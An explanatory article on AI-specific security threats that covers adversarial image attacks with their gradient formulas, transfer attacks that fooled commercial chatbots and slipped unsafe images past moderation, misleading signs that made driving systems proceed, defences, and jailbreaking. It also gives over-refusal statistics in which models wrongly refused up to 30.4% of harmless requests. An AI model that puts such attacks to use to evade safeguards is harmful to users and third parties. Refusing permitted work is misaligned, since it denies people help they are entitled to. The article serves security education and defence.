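# Security threats specific to AI: adversarial inputs, jailbreaking, prompt injection, model extraction and supply-chain risk

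## What counts as an attack on an AI component

Some attacks on computer systems exploit what an AI model has learned, or how it turns an input into an output. They can succeed even when the software around the model has no bugs. For example, a slightly altered picture of a stop sign can lead an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define the field by attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems".

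Almost every AI product combines ordinary software with an AI component. In a chatbot service, for example, programmers wrote the code for the login page and the customer database, and security teams have decades of practice at finding mistakes in code like that. The AI component is the part whose behaviour comes from training on data, so when it goes wrong there may be no faulty line of code to find. Whether ordinary IT security assessment can cover this part too, or needs a different kind of assessment beside it, depends on what the attacks exploit. That in turn depends on how developers make and run a model.

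### Training, weights and use

A model is a very large formula, f(x; w). Here x is the input, such as an image or a piece of text, and w is the weights, the numbers that determine the output for any input. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, according to the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025).

Training is the search for good values of the weights, w. For each example, software runs the input through the formula, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For general-purpose models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage called pre-training, which uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward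 outputs that people like and penalise ones they don't. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from post-training. This tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

After training, people use the model, a step engineers call inference. The weights normally stay fixed and only x changes. The developer may publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model) or keep them on its own servers and sell access (a closed model). Either way, the model is usually one part of a larger system. In the *Report*'s example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

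Attacks fall roughly into three kinds, based on the formula. An attacker can choose a harmful x, corrupt w by tampering with the training data or changing the numbers directly, or collect outputs and work backwards towards w. Reading the weights the way a reviewer reads source code doesn't help much in any of these cases. Vassilev prints the weights of a toy network, a few short lists of numbers like 0.6095 and −0.8295, and calls weights "meaningless to scan".

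### One sequence of tokens

For a language model, x is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model computes which tokens are likely to come next, software adds one of them to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Anything specific to the task has to be in that sequence. In a typical product, the sequence includes the developer's instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, and outside material such as a web page or a job applicant's CV.

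A chat template is a convention for joining these pieces together and marking who supplied which text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names ChatML as the most widely used. OpenAI (2025) documents the template for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message consists of a special start token (number 200006), the name of a role, another marker, the text, and a closing marker. When instructions conflict, the model should rank the five roles in this order: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output), tool.

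The model follows that ranking because of its training, and no separate piece of code checks that it did. This makes the ranking much weaker than access permissions, such as those that stop a guest account from deleting files. OpenAI's guide similarly warns that an output format specified in the developer message will "only influence the model's behavior", and that a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce the format with additional code.

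Developers also define the roles differently. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers another language model, describes the same encoding of a whole dialogue into one token sequence. The model's developers considered putting instructions in a higher-level system role, but decided to treat them as user messages and to put the material the model works on in a separate role called "input".

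The labels help, but the model still receives the labelled text as one stream of numbers. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that there is no distinction inside the model between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or running code. The model only produces tokens. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the developer message lists a function that looks up the current weather, and a user asks about San Francisco. The model outputs the function's name, the argument "San Francisco" and a marker that signals a tool call. Ordinary code then stops the model, runs the function, and pastes the result into the sequence under the tool's name. The model runs again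 on the extended sequence and either answers the user or calls another tool.

This loop matters for security in two ways. First, it adds text to the sequence that neither the developer nor the user wrote or read. The same mechanism that brings in a harmless weather reading also brings in emails from strangers. Second, the model's output now has effects outside the chat window. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

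### Threat models

"Is this model secure?" has no useful answer until someone specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses the same three headings and sorts the goals by the classic trio of computer security:

- **Integrity:** the attacker wants wrong or attacker-chosen outputs, such as the mislabelled stop sign.
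- **Availability:** the attacker wants to make the system slow or useless for other people. Some inputs do this by driving up the computation that a model needs.
- **Confidentiality:** the attacker wants information that should stay private, whether that is the weights, the training data or a user's documents.

Access means what the attacker can interact with. Some attackers can slip examples into the training data, and others can alter the weights. Many can only send queries, as any customer can. An attacker who can't send queries may still control something the model will read, such as a public web page.

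An attacker's knowledge of a system can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute exactly how a change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues give a good reason to study white-box attacks even on closed models, where they may seem unrealistic, which is that they test a system against the worst case. Their definition of "white-box" is stricter than many people's because it also requires knowledge of the training data. Under their scheme, someone who downloads all the weights of an open-weight model but lacks its training data is a "gray-box" attacker.

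An attacker can know a lot about a system but have little access to it. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on an open-weight model. An outsider can study the weights for months but can reach the assistant only by sending the company an email. The full threat model might list the attacker's goal as reading private correspondence (a breach of confidentiality), their access as writing text that the model reads, and their knowledge as the weights. A defence that holds against an attacker without the weights could fail against this one.

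### A test for "AI-specific"

An attack belongs to this subject if it would still succeed with all the hand-written code in the system bug-free.

Altering a stop sign so that an image classifier mislabels it clearly counts as an attack on an AI component. The label can come out wrong even when the camera software delivers every pixel correctly and the computer carries out every multiplication without error. The model's weights produce the wrong label for those pixels, so there is no bug for a programmer to patch.

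Using a stolen administrator password is clearly not an attack on an AI component, because the model plays no part. The thief could get into a payroll program the same way. But flawless login code lets in anyone who types the correct password, so a test based only on whether an attack would succeed against perfect code would misclassify this one. The test must be whether the attack would still succeed *through the AI component*, by exploiting what the model learned or how it processes input.

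The same reasoning applies if the thief uses the password to copy the weights. This is still ordinary theft, even though the stolen item is an AI model. By contrast, an attacker who reconstructs a model from its answers to queries, without breaking into the server, is using a method that works only because the target is a model.

An attack also isn't AI-specific just because the attacker uses AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, describes a February 2026 campaign in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step. AI was the attacker's tool rather than the target, and the remedy was basic password security.

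European law makes a similar distinction. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, separately lists measures for "AI specific vulnerabilities" in high-risk systems. The list covers data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not name jailbreaks or prompt injection, though the wording on inputs could plausibly be read to cover them.

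The test identifies where a weakness lies, not how much damage it can do. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes this point about the field's lists of attacks in general, noting that a successful attack on a model does not always breach the larger system. Mislabelling a stop sign does little harm in a photo album but could kill someone in a car.

### The main classes of attack

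The table sorts the classes by when the attack happens, what the attacker needs and what the victim could lose. The last column gives the nearest term in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

| Class | Life-cycle stage | Access the attacker needs | Main harm | NIST's 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Use | Control of an input, plus queries or weights to design it | Integrity | Evasion |
| Jailbreak | Use | Queries, as a user | Integrity: the provider's limits fail | Jailbreak, with "misuse enablement" as the goal |
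| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Content that the model reads | Integrity, availability or confidentiality | Indirect prompt injection |
| Model extraction | Use | Queries | Confidentiality | Model extraction |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Integrity or availability | Data poisoning |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Training data or weights, then an input with the trigger | Mainly integrity | Backdoor poisoning |
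| Tampered model | Supply, before use | Weights or model files | Mainly integrity | Model poisoning |

The harm column is the least exact of the five. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists eleven attack types by their technical mechanism and keeps the impacts in a separate scheme, because one technique can serve several goals. In indirect prompt injection, for example, the same kind of planted text can distort a summary, disable a search function or leak a user's files. Some cases, such as a model file that runs hidden code when someone opens it, also fit badly in any single row.

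### How NIST divides the field

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity and divides the rest by type of system. For predictive AI, such as a spam filter, which assigns a label or estimates a number, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, it again includes poisoning and model extraction, and adds direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

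NIST adds a fourth attacker goal for generative systems, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. There's a good case for separating this from integrity, because a jailbroken chatbot may give its user a correct and fluent answer that harms a third party. NIST also uses "privacy" where most of computer security uses "confidentiality", and applies it to secrets about the model as well as to personal data.

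In common usage, a jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model do what its provider trained or configured it to refuse. Prompt injection is untrusted text that the model treats as instructions, against the wishes of the developer or user it works for. NIST instead classifies attacks through prompts first by who is attacking. It calls any attack that the system's primary user makes through queries a "direct prompting attack". This category includes jailbreaks and "direct prompt injection", in which the user's text overrides higher-trust instructions such as the system prompt.

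If a shop configures its support bot to discuss only orders and a customer gets it to write an essay, the customer has overridden the system prompt, which NIST classes as direct prompt injection. This also fits the common definition of a jailbreak, because the shop configured the bot to refuse such requests. NIST's own taxonomy doesn't fully separate the two terms. Its glossary limits "jailbreak" to direct prompting attacks, but its chapter on generative AI also lists jailbreaking among the techniques for *indirect* injection, where the attacker is a third party.

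It is more useful for a defender to ask who wrote the hostile text. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, so a provider can ban the account, but the user is often the victim of an indirect prompt injection and may not notice it.

NIST is already revising the scheme. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft new edition dated 9 November, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 abstract used "AI". The substantive change is in coverage. NIST (2026) announced a focus on attacks against agents and a new index for them. Public comments close on 18 December 2026.

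## Adversarial inputs that make a model err

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model err, often in a way people do not notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that would most increase a neural network's prediction error. They found that a "hardly perceptible" change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. In one of their examples, reproduced in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), the classifier AlexNet mistakes a dog for an ostrich.

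### The search for a harmful change

Let x again be the input, here the pixel values of an image, and y its correct label. Training adjusts the weights w to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

*Find the change d that maximises L(x + d, y; w), where no entry of d is larger than ε.*

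The limit ε (epsilon) sets how much the attacker can change the input. A common choice for small photographs is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers call this an L∞ limit because it restricts the largest change to any single value. An L2 limit restricts the length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the allowed changes as a general set S, so the same formula also covers other kinds of change.

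An attacker who has the weights can use the gradient, which gives the loss's response to a small increase in each input value. Training software already computes gradients for the weights, and the same procedure works for the inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that needs only one such computation:

*d = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)*

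The attack raises each pixel value by ε if an increase would raise the loss, and lowers it by ε if a decrease would. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

The gradient is only accurate near the starting point, so one large step can overshoot. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), in which the attacker takes a small step, moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks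 that use other information.

### How small changes add up

A linear model shows why tiny changes to the inputs can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is positive, and for one picture the total is 0.1.

The attacker moves every input by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers it by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 1,000 changes lower it by 0.2. The score falls from 0.1 to −0.1, which flips the answer.

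Goodfellow and colleagues' general rule is that the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Images have many inputs, with 150,528 in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of the contributions cancel out. If each of the 1,000 inputs moved up or down by 0.02 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.006, a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. Training on noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two kinds of random noise, and their one-step attack still fooled the networks 86.2% and 90.4% of the time.

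The arithmetic also holds for a real linear model, a simple classifier for telling 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones.

### Attacking without the weights

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient, but if the service reports a confidence score, the attacker can estimate it by repeatedly making small changes to some pixels and seeing how the score changes. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original picture for as long as the label stays wrong. Both approaches can take many queries, which gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

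The other route is transfer. The attacker builds the adversarial input on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and then sends it to the target. The search requires no queries to the target.

Transfer attacks now work against commercial chatbots that accept images. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three openly available versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is trained to convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture's list resembles its caption's. The attack alters a source picture until CLIP's numbers for it resemble those for a different target picture and its captions. Earlier attacks compared only the numbers from CLIP's final layer, while this one uses several late layers. It also favours changes that work about equally well on all the surrogates, since those are less likely to depend on the quirks of one model.

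Ten commercial chatbots gave answers matching the attacker's target 77.1% of the time on average. Two earlier methods using the same surrogates reached 36.2% and 44.0%. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. Increasing reasoning effort did not reliably prevent the attack and sometimes made it more effective. Altering unsafe images also got them past content moderation, which is probably the most immediate practical use for an attacker.

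*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a similar attack working through the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. In one case all three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are single examples without success rates, so they show only that such images can still fool a model when submitted through a consumer product.

### Why adversarial inputs exist

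Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial errors to the near-linearity of neural networks. Engineers design these networks to behave in fairly linear ways because this makes them easier to train, so the sum in the worked example should roughly apply to them too. The success of a crude one-step attack supports this explanation.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested whether near-linearity explains adversarial inputs in deep networks. If it did, a network should behave linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial version. The networks tested were instead more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one, which is strong evidence against the explanation. Its arithmetic is still correct for models that are linear.

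Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined a feature as any function of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated after the worst allowed change to the input. In a cat picture, the shape of the ears is presumably a robust feature. A faint pattern in the pixels could be useful but non-robust, because a tiny change can reverse it. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so the model learns both kinds, and an attacker can then make it err by reversing the non-robust ones.

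They tested this with a clever experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They took each training picture and chose a wrong label for it.
2. They altered the picture slightly, so that an existing model would give it that wrong label.
3. They trained a new model from scratch on the altered pictures with their wrong labels. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled.
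4. They tested the new model on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

If adversarial changes carried no useful information, the new model should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. The second score is lower but more convincing. With random labels, the altered pictures could have contained a little visible information about the wrong class, which would have helped the model. With fixed labels, everything a person can see in the picture points to the wrong answer, so a model that relied on it would do worse on the test.

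This account also explains why adversarial inputs transfer between models. Two models that learn from similar data will pick up similar faint patterns, so a change that flips those patterns in one model will often flip them in the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled pictures. The kinds that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by adversarial inputs made for the original model.

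*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that some adversarial inputs have other causes.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a network from different random starting points and compared which adversarial inputs fooled each copy. An input that fooled only one copy probably exploited a blind spot in that copy's weights, and they call such an input an adversarial bug. A sizable share of the inputs from weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly manipulated features that the copies shared.

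Bugs are also fragile. After random crops, small rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of the images that Crawford and colleagues had designed not to transfer between models were classified correctly again, compared with only 4.5% of ordinary attack images. A defender may be able to remove a bug by retraining, but a new model trained on the same data will probably learn the same shared features again.

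In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient to generate images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They then estimated in how many independent directions those images vary. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20, depending on the method. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" fills almost all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to it.

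Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, as this theory predicts, but this is a correlation. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because people can recognise a cat in many images that no camera would produce, such as a photograph with a little static added. The human region is therefore surely larger than the set of natural photographs.

The features account has the best experimental support of the three, though bugs also produce some adversarial examples. The geometric account is compatible with both because it describes the shape of what a network has learned without explaining how training produced it.

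### Cases that test the definition

The definition of an adversarial input requires a deliberate alteration, so a classifier that mislabels an unaltered photograph has made an ordinary error. An attacker could still search for an unaltered photograph that the model mislabels and submit it. The harm might be the same, and testing the model's robustness to small changes would do little to measure this risk.

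A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it exceeds the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. It is still an adversarial input, because someone altered the input on purpose to make the model err. The formula can cover it with a different set of allowed changes, such as any change within a small patch.

Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the attacker doesn't control the pixels, which change with the camera's angle, the distance and the light. Attackers therefore search for one change that works on average over many simulated views. They also risk being noticed. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which proposes patches along a sign's edge, points out that attackers usually have to put stickers up in advance, and that road users will eventually notice a sign with something stuck over it. It adds that researchers developed many of these attacks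 for general image classification and later adapted them to traffic signs, which limits how well they fit real conditions.

Adversarial changes are often invisible, but they do not have to be. At the budget of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits, people can plainly see the change and still read the digits easily. The original label must still be correct for the model's answer to count as an error. If someone repaints a stop sign until every driver reads it as a speed limit, a model that classifies it as a speed limit has made no error. A claim of robustness is meaningless without a stated budget, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture.

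**An image that steers a chatbot or a robot.** The altered panda is clearly an adversarial input, even though the model outputs a description instead of a label. Attackers can also optimise an image to get past a chatbot's refusals, which makes the image a jailbreak as well.

A sign with printed words is harder to classify. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied drones and vehicles that decide what to do using a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. In one test, pedestrians were crossing in front of a simulated car while an attacker held up a sign reading "Proceed". The driving system correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system chose to go.

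An attack that searched over the wording, colour, size and position of signs together reached success rates of up to 95.5% in aerial object tracking, 81.8% in driving and 72.8% in drone landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate was at least 87% in the best case. The attacker had no access to the model's weights but knew the system prompt and could test signs on the model beforehand.

Burbano and colleagues call this attack indirect prompt injection, which fits because the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction. But the sign is also an adversarial input, because the word alone failed in the car test and the colours determined whether the attack worked. A defender has to treat it as both, since a defence against faint pixel changes will not stop a legible sign.

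*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) questions whether attackers can optimise signs like this in practice, because they can't control where a robot's camera will point and real signs follow familiar wording. The test on a real vehicle partly answers this objection, but the vehicle was a research robot, so the 87% figure is weak evidence about cars on public roads.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

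After 2013, researchers published many defences, but most failed once someone attacked them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, but an attacker who found another way to search could still find inputs that made the model err.

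The defences did this in three ways, and each had a counter:

- **A step without a usable gradient.** Some defences clean up the image before classifying it, using an operation that has no usable gradient. The cleaned image is almost the same as the original, so the attacker runs the cleaning step as normal but ignores it when computing the gradient.
- **Randomness.** Other defences transform the image at random, so each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
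- **Very long computations.** Some repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables and avoids differentiating through the loop.

These are adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker designs them with knowledge of the defence. They defeated six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partly, reducing accuracy to 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the seven proposals also included. Of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, one kept 15% accuracy under attack and the other, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%.

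Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has been too weak. One is that a one-step attack beats an iterated attack. Another is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, which makes no sense if both are working, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. A third is that an attack with no limit on its budget doesn't succeed every time.

Later researchers did test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences that had already undergone such tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a model the way a scanner checks a server for known flaws. Defences for language models have since run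 into the same problem.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training the model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues express it as two nested searches:

*Choose the weights w that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss L(x + d, y; w) that any allowed change d can cause.*

In practice, software runs PGD on each batch of training images, adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because each adjustment requires an attack first. Mądry and colleagues found that the method also requires a larger network.

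Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step version of adversarial training in 2014 and cut their network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained with the stronger PGD attack and reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Since then, the usual leaderboard has been RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its leaders as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

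| Benchmark | Budget | Leader's accuracy, no attack | Leader's accuracy, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the best defended model gets about 6 in 100 pictures wrong without any attack, and the attack adds about 18 more. That is a large improvement on 2017, but it's poor for a task that ordinary models have nearly solved. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress seems to have slowed, though someone may have done better since without submitting the result.

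The defence reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. Accuracy is lower even if no one ever attacks the model, which may be acceptable for a malware filter but not for a photo album.

The scores under attack are upper bounds because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, a stronger, undiscovered attack could lower them. All three leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after adversarial training that blocks small variations in the network's internal signals. Given what happened to the defences of 2018, an added step like this should be tested with attacks designed specifically against it, as well as the standard set.

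The scores also apply only to the kind of change tested. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten RobustBench models with several kinds of change at several budgets, and reports finding worst-case failures that a test with one kind of change would miss. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that training only on L∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

Robustness also does not mean that a model categorizes images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) supports this with a study of adversarially trained ImageNet models. Salvatore and colleagues likewise found that even the most robust networks confidently assign a class to vast numbers of images that people find meaningless.

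### Randomized smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, including changes that no one has thought of. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the exact guarantee for a method that works with any classifier, however large.

The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs the ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the L2 length of the attacker's change is below

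*R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))*

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Adding a change d to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to d, because then the shift moves the most copies out of class A. Even then, A keeps a majority until the cloud has moved by σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), which is again 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

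On ImageNet, their best model for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of test images. The share fell to 37% at a radius of 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. More noise gives a larger radius but also makes the pictures harder to classify. Accuracy on unattacked images was 67% for the model with the least noise and 44% for the one with the most.

These radii are small. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image, each value moves by less than half a step on the 255-step scale. The RobustBench budget for ImageNet allows every value to change by 4 steps, which gives a length of about 6.1. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that shifts every colour value under it by half the scale has a length of about 17. So the certificate covers the sticker on the road sign, a rotation of the sign or a shadow across it only if the resulting change in pixel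 values is tiny.

The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. A smoothed classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still have a certificate for that answer. Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so software estimates them from many noisy copies of the input. This makes each answer slower and leaves a small, adjustable chance that the certificate is wrong.

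An attacker can exploit the certificate. The 2021 survey describes a "Shadow Attack", which makes changes larger than the certified bound but still hard to notice, such as smooth shifts in shading. The model then gives a wrong answer for the altered image, along with a certificate that this answer is robust.

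## Jailbreaking a model into breaking its own rules

An adversarial input makes a model make a mistake, while a jailbreak gets it to help with something its provider wanted it to refuse, such as a cyberattack. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection.

### Hard cases

A customer who talks a shop's support bot into printing its system prompt has jailbroken it only if someone configured the bot to keep the prompt secret. Vassilev and colleagues list "prompt extraction" as a privacy compromise, separate from misuse. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes its own system prompts and doesn't try to stop users from extracting them, so extracting one breaks no rule.

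A web page can also contain text that gets a model to drop its refusals. The same text is a jailbreak when a user writes the page and tells the model to read it, but indirect prompt injection when a stranger plants it to make other people's assistants misbehave.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that basic techniques do this cheaply. This fits the wording of the definition, but it makes more sense to class it as tampering with a model, because the attacker changes the weights w instead of finding a clever input x. The attacker can also switch off any monitoring, and the provider can't patch a copy it doesn't host.

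### Why refusal training fails

Training a model to help and training it to refuse adjust the same weights. No separate rule determines which tendency prevails for a given input, so an attacker looks for inputs where the tendency to help is stronger.

Defense and attack are especially hard to separate in cybersecurity, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that a request for defensive work can produce much of what an attacker needs.

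Biology test results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, show the tension between responding safely to dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-5.4 responded safely to 96.1% of the most severe requests but wrongly refused 30.4% of harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless requests, but it responded safely to fewer of the most severe ones (94.3%). Better training can still improve both rates. GPT-5.5, for example, did better than GPT-5.2 on each.

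Refusal training also covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. Pre-training exposes a model to many languages, formats and codes, but developers can write refusal examples for only some of them. A model may understand a dangerous request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute found that, across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

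Automated search can find jailbreaks, just as gradient search can find adversarial images. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time. Further fixes reduced this to 0%, though that result applies only to this one attack.

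Other jailbreaks make the model perform noticeably worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two that disguised requests and answers. Claude Opus 4's score on the same science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

### What better refusal training buys

To strengthen refusals, developers collect harmful requests, including known jailbreaks, and train the model to decline them. They also train it on harmless requests that look similar, so that it is less likely to refuse those by mistake, and repeat the process with new attacks. Most of the extra computing happens during training, since no second model has to run when a customer asks a question.

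OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to beat earlier GPT models. However, half of those prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing.

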